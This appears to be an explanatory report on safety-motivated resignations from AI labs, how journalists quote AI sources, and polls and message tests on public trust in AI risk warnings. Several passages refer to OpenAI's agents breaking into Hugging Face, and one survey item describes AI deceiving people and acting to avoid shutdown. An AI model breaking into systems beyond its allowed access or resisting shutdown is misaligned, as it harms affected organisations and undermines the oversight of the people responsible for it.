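David Robinson also had that advantage. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay and wrote that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) found no reported connection between his exit and the dismissals.

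Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable, citing the break-in at Hugging Face as his example. He thought frontier labs needed the kind of rigour found in nuclear power plants, which do not wait for accidents to reveal problems. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security.

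Robinson's warning was narrower than Coxon's and easier to assess. Readers can judge it against OpenAI's record of launches and incidents without taking a view on extinction. Robinson had also spent years doing the work he criticised, so he knew first-hand how OpenAI prepared a launch. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so most of his knowledge of its leaders couldn't be first-hand.

### Leaving or staying

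On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio advised other lab staff to resign as well, in an article called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. As a professor, he didn't have to take this step himself.

The people who signed the July letter had instead spoken publicly and kept their jobs. The letter has clear strengths as evidence of what insiders think, because over a thousand people signed it and they could still see the newest models. But signing was fairly safe, at least for staff whose leaders had also signed, so a signature is weaker evidence of each person's conviction than a resignation. Nobody can work out what share of lab staff supported the letter without also knowing how many saw it and declined to sign.

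The letter had some effect, since policymakers had echoed its concerns before September. But one researcher who left got a faster and louder political response than the thousand who stayed, so someone who only wanted attention would follow Bengio's advice.

Coxon's thread was convincing partly because of people who hadn't left. Hubinger and Marks could confirm his account because they still worked at Anthropic, and METR's investigators needed people at OpenAI to talk to. If every worried employee resigned, the next person to leave with a warning might have no colleagues willing to confirm it. Staying also has risks, since OpenAI dismissed Korbak over how he had talked to METR.

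## Whom journalists quote about AI

Many people learned about Coxon from news reports, and the journalists who wrote them had to decide what to call him and whom else to quote. Researchers study such choices with content analysis, coding a sample of news items by fixed rules. Several teams have counted the sources quoted in articles about AI, but none appears to have counted former employees separately, so the evidence on how often reporters quote them, compared with professors and executives, is indirect.

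### How a content analysis works

Researchers' choice of outlets, period and search terms affects whom they find quoted. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) points out that six of the most comprehensive studies of AI coverage relied mainly on the New York Times, while the wider public tends to get its news from free websites. The business publications Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider supplied about a quarter of the 7,983 American articles in the sample for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Business reporters presumably quote more executives than other reporters, so a sample like this may make executives look more dominant than they are on the evening news.

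*Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) covers 905 articles on ChatGPT and similar tools, found by searching ten German newspapers and magazines for the period from November 2022 to April 2024. The researchers excluded articles about AI in general that didn't mention such tools, so a story only about superintelligence would have been left out. They used software to find every personal name, then kept only the people each article quoted, directly or indirectly.

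Researchers then use a codebook, a set of rules for putting each person in a category. Two people using the same codebook can still disagree, so a second person codes some of the material and the researchers compare the results. The usual measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is one minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when coders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

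Alpha matters most for rare categories. Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 quoted people as former lab employees, but only two people are on both lists. The coders agree about 94 of the 100 people, but alpha is only 0.37, because almost everyone was easy to rule out. Lüders and colleagues had some trouble of this kind when they coded each person's type of expertise. Alpha was 0.67 in their first trial and 0.90 after they refined the rules, but in the final coding it fell below 0.8, which they say allows only tentative conclusions.

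The main studies of AI coverage report shares of people or articles, which give one sentence in the last paragraph the same weight as an interview that fills the page. To measure prominence, a coder would have to record whether the headline mentions a quoted person, how far down their first quotation comes and how many words they get.

### Industry and academic sources

*An Industry-Led Debate*, the best-known early study, was published in 2018 by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen. It covered eight months of reporting in six UK outlets, and nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Of the different people quoted, 33% came from industry and 17% from academia. Researchers in Canada found a very similar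 situation, according to an essay republished by Nieman Lab. In the United States, Chuan and colleagues (2019) found company sources in about 65% of 399 newspaper articles and researchers in 29%.

AI became a much bigger story after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024. People working in commercial technology made up 67% of those quoted and 61% of those mentioned, while civil society organisations made up only 3.5% of those mentioned. Lüders and colleagues found a very different balance in Germany, where companies and science had almost equal shares and politicians and officials made up another 12%.

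| Study | Coverage | What it counted | Industry | Academia or science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months | Different people quoted | 33% | 17% |
| Chuan and colleagues | US newspapers, 2009 to 2018 | Articles with such a source | 65% | 29% |
| Barakat | New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Within the other 33% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, 2022 to 2024 | People quoted, once per article | 30% | 30% |

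These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies counted different things. Even within Germany the results conflict. Meißner hand-coded 560 articles that major online outlets published in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and found that industry voices clearly dominated (*Risks and opportunities of 'generative A.I.'*, 2024). Lüders and colleagues studied printed newspapers over a longer period, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

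How sources are categorised can also explain much of the result. Lüders and colleagues first counted everyone at a research organisation as science, including people in company labs such as Google DeepMind, and science and industry were tied. When they moved the scientists with links to outside interests to industry, 54 of the 1,247 people in total, industry led by 34% to 26%. Putting a fairly small group in the wrong category can therefore change the headline result.

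Many of the academics whom reporters quote have had industry ties as well. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) searched 114 news outlets, up to September 2019, for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation got 65% of the news mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. In each country the ten most mentioned academics got at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the 150 got none. An academic's citation count had no detectable relation to how often the press mentioned them.

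Working with a company may bring academics attention, since companies have bigger press offices than universities. Brennen and colleagues note that it could also be that companies hire academics who are already famous. Either way, former employees and professors are hard to compare as separate groups, because some people, such as Geoffrey Hinton, have been both.

Coverage can also quote industry sources heavily without flattering the industry. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 that found them more critical of AI than earlier research had assumed. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found a mostly cautious tone in three major US dailies, though articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Some industry sources also give warnings. Lüders and colleagues,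 for example, illustrate their coding with Sam Altman's statement on Twitter that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited".

### Coverage of extinction risk

Reporters wrote a lot about danger in the months after ChatGPT's release. Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted UK headlines from the first five months of 2023 and put 248 of them, or 37%, under "impending danger", the largest group. *SCI-FI-PILLED MALE MYTH-MAKING* (Horváthová, 2025), a London School of Economics dissertation on how UK news covered AI as a threat to human existence, reports these figures. To identify who promotes that idea, Horváthová read selected articles closely until new ones added no new themes, which is a reasonable way to find arguments but can't produce a percentage.

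*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) studied who writes press articles about AI in Sweden, rather than whom those articles quote. Academics wrote many of the articles on long-term risk, but computer scientists, the largest group of academic authors, wrote none of them. Most came from people in mathematics, economics and philosophy, and none came from politicians or people from non-governmental organisations. A former lab employee could look like the technical expert missing from this group.

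Warnings may briefly change who gets quoted. In the German papers, people who used AI or felt its effects were at first the largest group quoted. In April 2023, the month after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, people who build AI rose to 35% of those quoted and people who evaluate its effects rose to 18%, compared with 15% for the users. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter may have caused the change, which didn't last. This is a guess based on one month and about 130 quoted people.

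### Where former employees end up in the codebook

Most codebooks sort people by their organisation. That works for someone with one job, but it would split former employees across several categories. Jan Leike went to Anthropic and would count as industry. So, probably, would Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund. Miles Brundage would count as non-profit and Hinton as science. Coxon had no organisation in the week after he resigned, so a coder might file him under "industry", because reporters called him an Anthropic researcher, or under "other". A former employee who joined a campaign group would count as an activist.

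The "industry" category is the most misleading. If an article quotes Leike's complaints about OpenAI and then a spokesperson's denial, a coder who counts Leike as industry will record two industry sources and no others. The article will look dominated by industry, even though one of the two sources is criticizing the company. Criticism like this could make up some of the industry share in studies since 2023, probably a small part, but nobody has measured it.

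Lüders and colleagues thought about insiders more carefully than most, but their rules for deciding who counts as an expert still produce odd results. A coder first checks that the person says something about language models. If the article calls the person an expert, the coder accepts the label and goes on to the type of expertise. If it doesn't, the coder checks whether the person supplies information that only insiders have, such as company secrets. A whistleblower who offers nothing else does not count as an expert. They reason that an expert is someone other people can consult, and nobody knows to ask about a secret until an insider reveals it.

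That is a sensible definition of an expert, but it favors the wrong kind of claim for anyone interested in AI warnings. If William Saunders had told a German reporter only about OpenAI's security holes, a claim that depends on having worked there, he would not have counted as an expert unless the reporter called him one. A former colleague who offered only a date for superintelligence would easily have passed the insider test, even though that claim doesn't depend on having worked at OpenAI.

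Experts who have built AI systems count as "performative" experts, meaning that they have the practical skill to make such systems, whether or not they can explain in detail how the systems work. One example given is Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who worked on the company's language model LaMDA. He is famous for saying that LaMDA was sentient, a question that engineering skill doesn't settle. The category also includes any developer whom a reporter asked about a new app.

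A better study would record current and past employers separately, so that one person could be counted as both a professor and a former Google employee. For each former employee, it would record the person's job, how long ago they left, whether they quit or were fired, and whether the quotation contains a non-public fact, a forecast or an opinion. It would also record how the reporter described the person, where the quotation appeared in the article and whether the company replied.

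The sample would have to be large. If former employees were 3% of the people quoted, the German study's 1,247 would include about 37 of them, too few to draw many conclusions about their prominence. Finding 400 would take nearly 10,000 articles at the same rate. Software could do some of the sorting. Hohenwalde, Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found in *ChatGPT’s potential for quantitative content analysis* that giving ChatGPT a codebook written for humans wasn't enough to sort the people in German news articles. They then combined name-finding software with a prompt designed for the task. Someone would still need to check career histories, since an article may not mention an old job.

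Even a large sample of articles would leave out the people whom no reporter quoted. The researchers would therefore also need a list of departures compiled from sources other than the news, perhaps public farewell posts, and similar lists of warnings by professors and executives. They could then compare what share of each list got any coverage.

### Why a resignation makes a good story

In 1965, Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge proposed that an event is more likely to become news if, among other things, it happens quickly enough to suit a newspaper's schedule, is about a particular person, involves powerful people, is surprising or is bad. According to Lüders and colleagues, Daniel Nölleke later applied the same idea to experts and found that much of their value to journalists comes from traits such as prominence, reliability and speaking concisely. Other scholars write of "opportune witnesses",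 whom journalists choose because they support a point the journalist already wants to make.

A resignation makes a good news story. It happens on a particular day, whereas the risk of extinction changes little from one day to the next. It involves a named person who has just done something drastic and can explain why. It also sets that person against a rich and famous company, which usually responds, so the reporter can easily get both sides of the conflict. Reporters also hope that someone who left recently knows something the company hasn't announced. A professor who has held the same view since 2015 gives an editor no reason to run a story today unless there is something new to report, such as an open letter or a paper.

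Former employees also solve a sourcing problem for reporters. Brennen and colleagues note that decades of research show reporters regularly turn to official and elite sources, and that generalists with little knowledge of science do much of the reporting on it. For news about a lab, the official source is the lab's press office. A former employee still has some of the lab's standing but doesn't need its permission to give an interview, unless a contract requires it. *Big Tech whistleblowing*, a study of Frances Haugen's memoir, argues that the public increasingly depends on insiders to learn how big technology companies work, although the power of those companies limits what insiders can achieve.

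Once one reporter has quoted someone, others tend to follow. British technology journalists told Brennen and colleagues that they go back to people who give quick, usable quotes, and some admitted to taking quotes from other outlets' articles. One said that reporters find somebody with "a plausible manner" and stick with them for too long. This may help explain why the same few names come up whenever someone leaves a lab. Ten articles quoting Coxon therefore don't amount to ten independent judgements that he was worth quoting.

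Departing staff can also make themselves easier to cover. The Columbia Journalism Review compared Haugen with Sophie Zhang, another former Facebook employee who disclosed what she knew, and described the professional help behind Haugen's success. Haugen's publicist was a former aide to Barack Obama, and a non-profit provided her lawyers. The Wall Street Journal published eleven articles from her documents before she gave eighteen other outlets access. Her planning mattered as well as the strength of her evidence, and Coxon's newspaper exclusive was a smaller example of such planning.

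Journalists are more likely to quote former employees of companies they already write about. In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic’s ‘good guy’ play isn’t changing that*, the media-measurement firm Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI got 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. These figures measure coverage of companies, not of the people quoted, but they suggest that before 2026, a reporter could more easily have persuaded an editor to run a story about someone leaving OpenAI than about someone leaving Anthropic.

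Outside money may also affect sourcing. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to spend several months in newsrooms covering AI. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC News because one of these fellows wrote its story about the company's legal threats against critical non-profits. OpenAI objected to who had paid for the story, not to the reporting itself. A content analysis could check whether these fellows quote former employees more than other reporters do.

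### What headlines call the speaker

A headline usually has room for two or three words about the speaker, and readers see them before the claim. Editors can describe the same person very differently. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, the Independent's headline called him an "AI safety expert", PC Gamer's called him the company's "safety lead" and another outlet's called him an "Anthropic researcher". "Expert" implies knowledge, while "lead" implies a senior rank, which Anthropic disputed. The Associated Press called Coxon a "researcher", the Philadelphia Inquirer called Coxon a "worker" and Axios used "whistleblower".

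The label "whistleblower" gives a speaker the most credibility, because it implies that there was something to reveal and that the speaker has revealed it. Weiss-Blatt (2022) quotes two headlines about Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. The Washington Post's began "Former security chief claims", which gives his qualification and leaves open whether the claim is true. CNN's used "Ex-Twitter exec blows the whistle" before adding that he was "alleging" something. Both were defensible, because Zatko was making specific allegations about security. The label is harder to defend for people who disclosed very little, such as the "Right to Warn" signatories, whom Platformer's headline called whistleblowers.

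The word "insider" suits claims about what happens inside a lab. But in the Axios headline "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans", it makes a forecast sound like leaked information.

The press's nickname for Hinton, "Godfather of AI", presents him as a founder of the field who is worried about what it has become. It suggests expertise and regret, but not access. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* used the nickname when covering the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, under a headline that credited the warning to "Big Tech" and suggested it might be hype.

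Other outlets described the signatories of the same statement differently. The New York Times headline, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), makes the statement sound like an admission by the people responsible. CNN (2023) wrote of "top industry leaders" in one sentence and "technologists and academics" in the next. All of these descriptions fit some of the signatories. But "Big Tech" alone would give readers reason to suspect the signatories' motives, and "industry leaders" alone leaves out the many professors who signed.

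Labels also leave out a speaker's earlier beliefs. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that the rationality and effective altruism communities shape the debate on AI risk, and that news coverage should reflect this. Many people in both movements have worried about AI for years. Membership doesn't make anyone wrong, and plenty of people who leave labs don't belong to either. But when a speaker does, "former OpenAI researcher" suggests that the worry came from working at OpenAI. "Former OpenAI researcher who was worried about AI before joining" would tell readers more.

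## Whom the public trusts on AI and whose warnings persuade

A label like "former OpenAI researcher" helps a speaker only if the audience trusts the kind of person it describes. Pollsters have asked about university researchers and company executives often enough to show which group people trust more. None of the surveys covered here reports a result for former employees, so we can mostly only guess how much the public trusts them.

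### University researchers and "AI scientists"

The most useful survey comes from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 pause letter. Its pollster asked 2,000 US adults, by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, whom they most trusted for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities came first, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents also trusted international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, though one in five trusted nobody.

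Some groups were much more distrustful than others. The share who trusted nobody was 35% among people who had never used AI, 29% among both conservatives and rural residents, and 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. Very concerned people are presumably the most receptive audience for a resignation warning, but former employees can't assume that these readers will trust them.

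University researchers lost their lead among the respondents who scored lowest on Bryson Gillette's 16 questions testing knowledge of what AI can already do. The bottom 15%, or about 300 people, trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers and "AI company executives and engineers" equally. The scoring is a bit suspect because the "correct" answers include that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who thinks such claims are exaggerated would lose marks for saying so.

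The survey's sponsor campaigns for tighter control of AI, and some of the wording may have favoured researchers. Respondents read that "many AI researchers believe" superhuman AI could follow soon after AI that matches human experts. If they read this before the question about trust, it may have encouraged them to see researchers as the authorities. But companies also did poorly on a separate question about who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. They came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

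An Annenberg Public Policy Center study in *PNAS Nexus* seems to suggest the opposite. Dror Walter and colleagues surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 about scientists in different fields. On a five-point trustworthiness scale, AI scientists averaged 2.97, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. AI scientists did worst on unintended consequences, scoring 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, while climate scientists scored 2.99 on the same measure.

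These results are compatible. The Future of Life Institute's survey compares sources of advice on AI, while the Annenberg study compares AI scientists with scientists in other fields, so professors can be the most trusted people on AI even if the public has doubts about the whole field. The term "AI scientist" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a professor or someone on OpenAI's payroll. Respondents who pictured an OpenAI employee were rating lab staff, and a former employee whom a newspaper calls an AI scientist might face the same distrust.

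Political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in Americans' views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. When the study ended in 2025, Americans had not yet divided along party lines over whether to trust AI experts.

### Company executives

In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology leaders they trusted "to act responsibly on AI" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). A majority distrusted each of the nine, according to Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him, and Palantir's Alex Karp did worst, with 19%. Sam Altman ranked near the top, although 69% distrusted him. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 30% trusted Elon Musk, 29%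 Mark Zuckerberg and 24% Dario Amodei.

Surprisingly, Amodei did worse than Zuckerberg despite having warned about AI for years, probably because many young people hadn't heard of him. For each executive with both figures available, the "trust" and "don't trust" shares add up to 100%, so either the poll had no "don't know" option or the published figures leave those answers out. If there was no such option, people who didn't recognise Amodei's name would probably have ticked "don't trust", so his 24% may partly reflect how well known he is.

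Polls that don't name anyone also have unfavorable results. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people aren't fans of the big AI firms. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

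Differences in the wording of these questions affect the answers. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), put to Americans on 13 November, is about the leaders of major AI companies as a group. The phrase "in general" invites a judgement of character, while the CNBC question is about conduct. Neither is about whether people believe what an executive tells them.

A poll for Politico came closer to that. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. About half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look powerful or important. The rest presumably weren't sure.

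So many people seem to think the executives are sincere without trusting them to behave well, though the samples differ because the CNBC poll covered only young adults. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) similarly found that Musk's warnings about AI made an impression on many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. These views are consistent, since people can believe a warning and still want someone else to manage the danger.

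Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes from the Politico poll that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". That overstates the result, because people can think Altman means what he says and also think he is wrong. But if half the public already thinks the chief executives are sincere, a former employee can gain an advantage by looking sincere mainly among the other half.

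### Why former employees are missing

These surveys are a decent guide to how much the public trusts professors compared with executives, because most people know roughly what both jobs are and the Future of Life Institute's survey listed both in the same question. None of that survey's categories fits former employees. The closest was "AI company executives and engineers", so a respondent who would trust an engineer like William Saunders but not Altman could not record that distinction. Someone thinking of Coxon might have chosen that category or "nobody".

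If a pollster added "people who used to work at AI companies" to the list, the answers would depend on what kind of former employee respondents imagined. "Someone who left OpenAI because of safety concerns" sounds more principled than "someone OpenAI dismissed for leaking", though some people who have been described the second way say the first is closer to the truth. A good survey would give different descriptions to different respondents and compare the answers.

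Until then, the best guess is that former employees rank below university researchers and above executives. Most of the sources that did well in the Future of Life Institute's survey are not paid by AI companies, and the same is true of many people who have left a lab. But the ranking could easily change depending on how former employees are described.

Even an accurate measure of public trust in former employees as a group would poorly predict how persuasive any one of them is. The CNBC poll found a gap of 16 percentage points within one group, between its most and least trusted executives. Former employees are at least as varied, ranging from Geoffrey Hinton to people who spent a few months in the job and have no public profile. Audiences also react to what a speaker says, and a distrusted speaker who says something surprising can gain credibility.

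To persuade the public, trusted people also have to reach it. Respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey mostly got their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Many people who never come across a trusted professor's work were already on X, where Coxon's thread appeared.

How persuasive a warning is may also depend on who passes it on. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), based on 1,048 US adults surveyed on 6 May, calculated net trust, the share who trust a source minus the share who don't. It was positive only for respondents themselves and their family and friends, and negative for news organisations and AI companies. If people extend the same trust to what they read, a former employee's warning might be more persuasive when a friend or relative shares it than when a newspaper prints it. A survey that covered only trust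 in former employees would miss this difference.

### Executives' warnings compared with a real incident

To find out whose warnings persuade people, researchers have to test messages on them. Engagious, an American research firm, did this in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how much they like each line.

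The dial-test script for 28 and 29 July 2026 argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Musk's support for Donald Trump in the 2024 election evidently wasn't enough to make the argument convincing to conservatives.

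For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. The firm called the effect "sizable". Listeners who might have dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering in July now had an example of something that had already happened.

The comparison isn't clean because other things changed between the two rounds. The August script dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had fallen flat, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also openly admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. The full extent of the break-in came out between the rounds as well. Focus groups are small, and Engagious describes the reactions without giving scores.

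The test also compared three famous speakers with an event, so it can't show whether a different speaker would have done better than the executives. A former employee might also have failed to persuade conservatives if they wanted evidence rather than another person's opinion. The result does suggest that former employees should describe an incident if they know of one. Coxon did so when he mentioned the break-in, although he had no part in it and an outsider could have made the same point.

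Participants in the July groups also supported all six policies they heard about, including compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for crises, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This makes persuasion harder to define, because a warning can fail to convince someone that AI might kill everyone and still be followed by support for the speaker's policy. Researchers need to measure belief in the risk separately from support for the policy.

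### Tests of different arguments

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested topics instead of speakers. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something similarly permanent). On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw four random messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

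This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), forces respondents to choose between messages, since many would otherwise rate them all highly. Jobs and children scored highest. Existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores only compare the messages with each other, so they can't show that warnings about extinction don't work, or that the top-scoring message does. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the paper argues for the kind of campaign its results support.

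In the test, messages about jobs and children did better when they spelled out a risk than when they appealed to consensus or to what other people think. If that carries over to former employees, describing what could go wrong would work better than saying "many of my colleagues are frightened." But the test didn't attribute messages to named people, so applying it to former employees is speculative.

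Coxon's thread, with its line about AI killing everyone, used the theme that came last in this test, yet it got more attention than any previous resignation warning. This seems to fit Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that a stark message about death can catch the public's attention and then be dismissed, because people avoid thinking about their own mortality. Their evidence includes Google searches for "AI extinction", which peaked when the one-sentence extinction statement came out in May 2023 but remained very low overall. But they did their fieldwork nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the Engagious groups suggest that a real incident makes the danger easier to believe.

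### The pilot with an "experts are worried" text

In a small study, Noah Wilson compared an appeal to experts with three other arguments by randomly assigning 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. One reported that experts were worried about AI. Another explained how a system that follows its goals literally might do harm, a third made an analogy about superintelligence, and the last told a story in which people gradually lose control. Readers then reported how the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation.

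Overall, 79% said they had become more concerned. The story about losing control had the highest average and the text about literal goals had the lowest, but the differences between the four texts weren't statistically significant (p = 0.179 for concern and 0.400 for regulation). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if all the texts were equally effective.

With 25 readers per text, the study was too small to tell whether the experts text worked as well as the others. Wilson estimates the size of the differences in concern as *f* = 0.228, where *f* is roughly the spread between the groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. If the true value were that large, a study would need a little over 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a study with 100 people would miss it more often than not.

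Wilson also reads too much into these numbers. The *f* of 0.228 measures how much the four texts differed from each other in their effect, but he takes it as a sign that the texts had a moderate effect on readers. For regulation, *f* was 0.176, which he calls a small to medium effect. With four groups of 25, chance would produce a figure of about that size even if the texts were identical, so there is no sign that one text changed support for regulation more than another.

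The 79% is hard to interpret as well. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to say it worried them. Twenty of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and family.

We would learn little about former employees from even a large version of this study. The experts text cited a philosopher who studies existential risk, a survey of about 2,700 AI researchers, and an open letter signed by professors such as Yoshua Bengio and businessmen such as Musk. A reader who found the text convincing might have been responding to any of these sources.

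### One speaker before a live audience

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured the effect of a single speaker. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard in March 2026. After his 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Attendees estimated the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before and after the event.

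Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most didn't change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved by 12 percentage points on average, and those who had heard a great deal moved by three. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate. This fits the older finding that speakers have the most influence over people who haven't made up their minds.

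But people who go to a talk based on a book with that title aren't typical, and this audience started at about 50%, compared with 5% for the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey. The analysis leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people in the room, including 40 who answered only at the beginning. Some of those 40 may have left because they weren't convinced. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors.

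There was also no second speaker to compare with Soares, so the rise could have come from his standing, his arguments, Kestin's questions or an hour spent thinking about extinction. None of these message tests changed only the speaker, and none used a former employee's warning.

### Polls before and after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's thread looks like a natural experiment because a very large audience saw a former employee's warning within two days, and polls taken afterwards might show whether it changed minds. The first result to appear is easy to mistake for evidence that it did. On Wednesday 9 September, the day after he resigned, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. It found 68% in favour of and 25% against a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.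 Common Dreams presented the result alongside the news that whistleblowers were speaking out.

The warnings probably did not produce the 68%. Coxon posted his thread on the Tuesday evening, and a poll of this size normally takes days to run and analyse, so nearly all the interviews, and probably every one, must have come before it. Sanders and Casar had announced the bill the week before, which explains why the pollster was asking about it.

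Support for a pause wasn't new either. Almost a year earlier, just under two-thirds of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey had backed an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. A few days after the thread, the Politico poll found only 48% in favour of pausing. Treating the Data for Progress and Politico polls as a before and an after would imply that Coxon's resignation reduced support for a pause by 20 percentage points.

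The three polls asked different questions, so all of them could be accurate accounts of the same public. Data for Progress described a bill and asked whether people supported it. Public First offered a choice between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and carrying on because of the benefits, and 31% chose to carry on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

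Polls about the danger itself are equally hard to compare. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March. Quinnipiac also released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with a different subtitle, on 30 September. An Associated Press and NORC poll, which Fortune covered in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), followed in October.

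| When | What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| March 2026 | Somewhat or very concerned about AI | 80% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Published 30 September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
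| Published 8 October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | Fortune |

The change from 53% in October 2025 to 63% in September 2026 could be a real rise or could hide a fall. The 63% includes 26% who called the risk "moderate", and a moderate risk needn't be a likely one. Without them, the September figure is the 37% who called the risk "significant" or "almost certain", which would be a fall of 16 points rather than a rise of ten.

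The 80% and the 73% don't measure the same thing, even though both come from Quinnipiac polls, because concern about AI covers jobs, electricity bills and faked videos as well as human survival.

Public opinion of AI had also been worsening for at least a year before Coxon resigned. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and by March 2026 that had risen to 55%. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 32% expected AI to have positive effects on society. In January 2026, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that 26% did, using the same question. That drop is only just larger than chance could produce between two samples of about 1,100 people, but it is consistent with the Quinnipiac results. A further rise in worry by late September could simply be a continuation of this trend.

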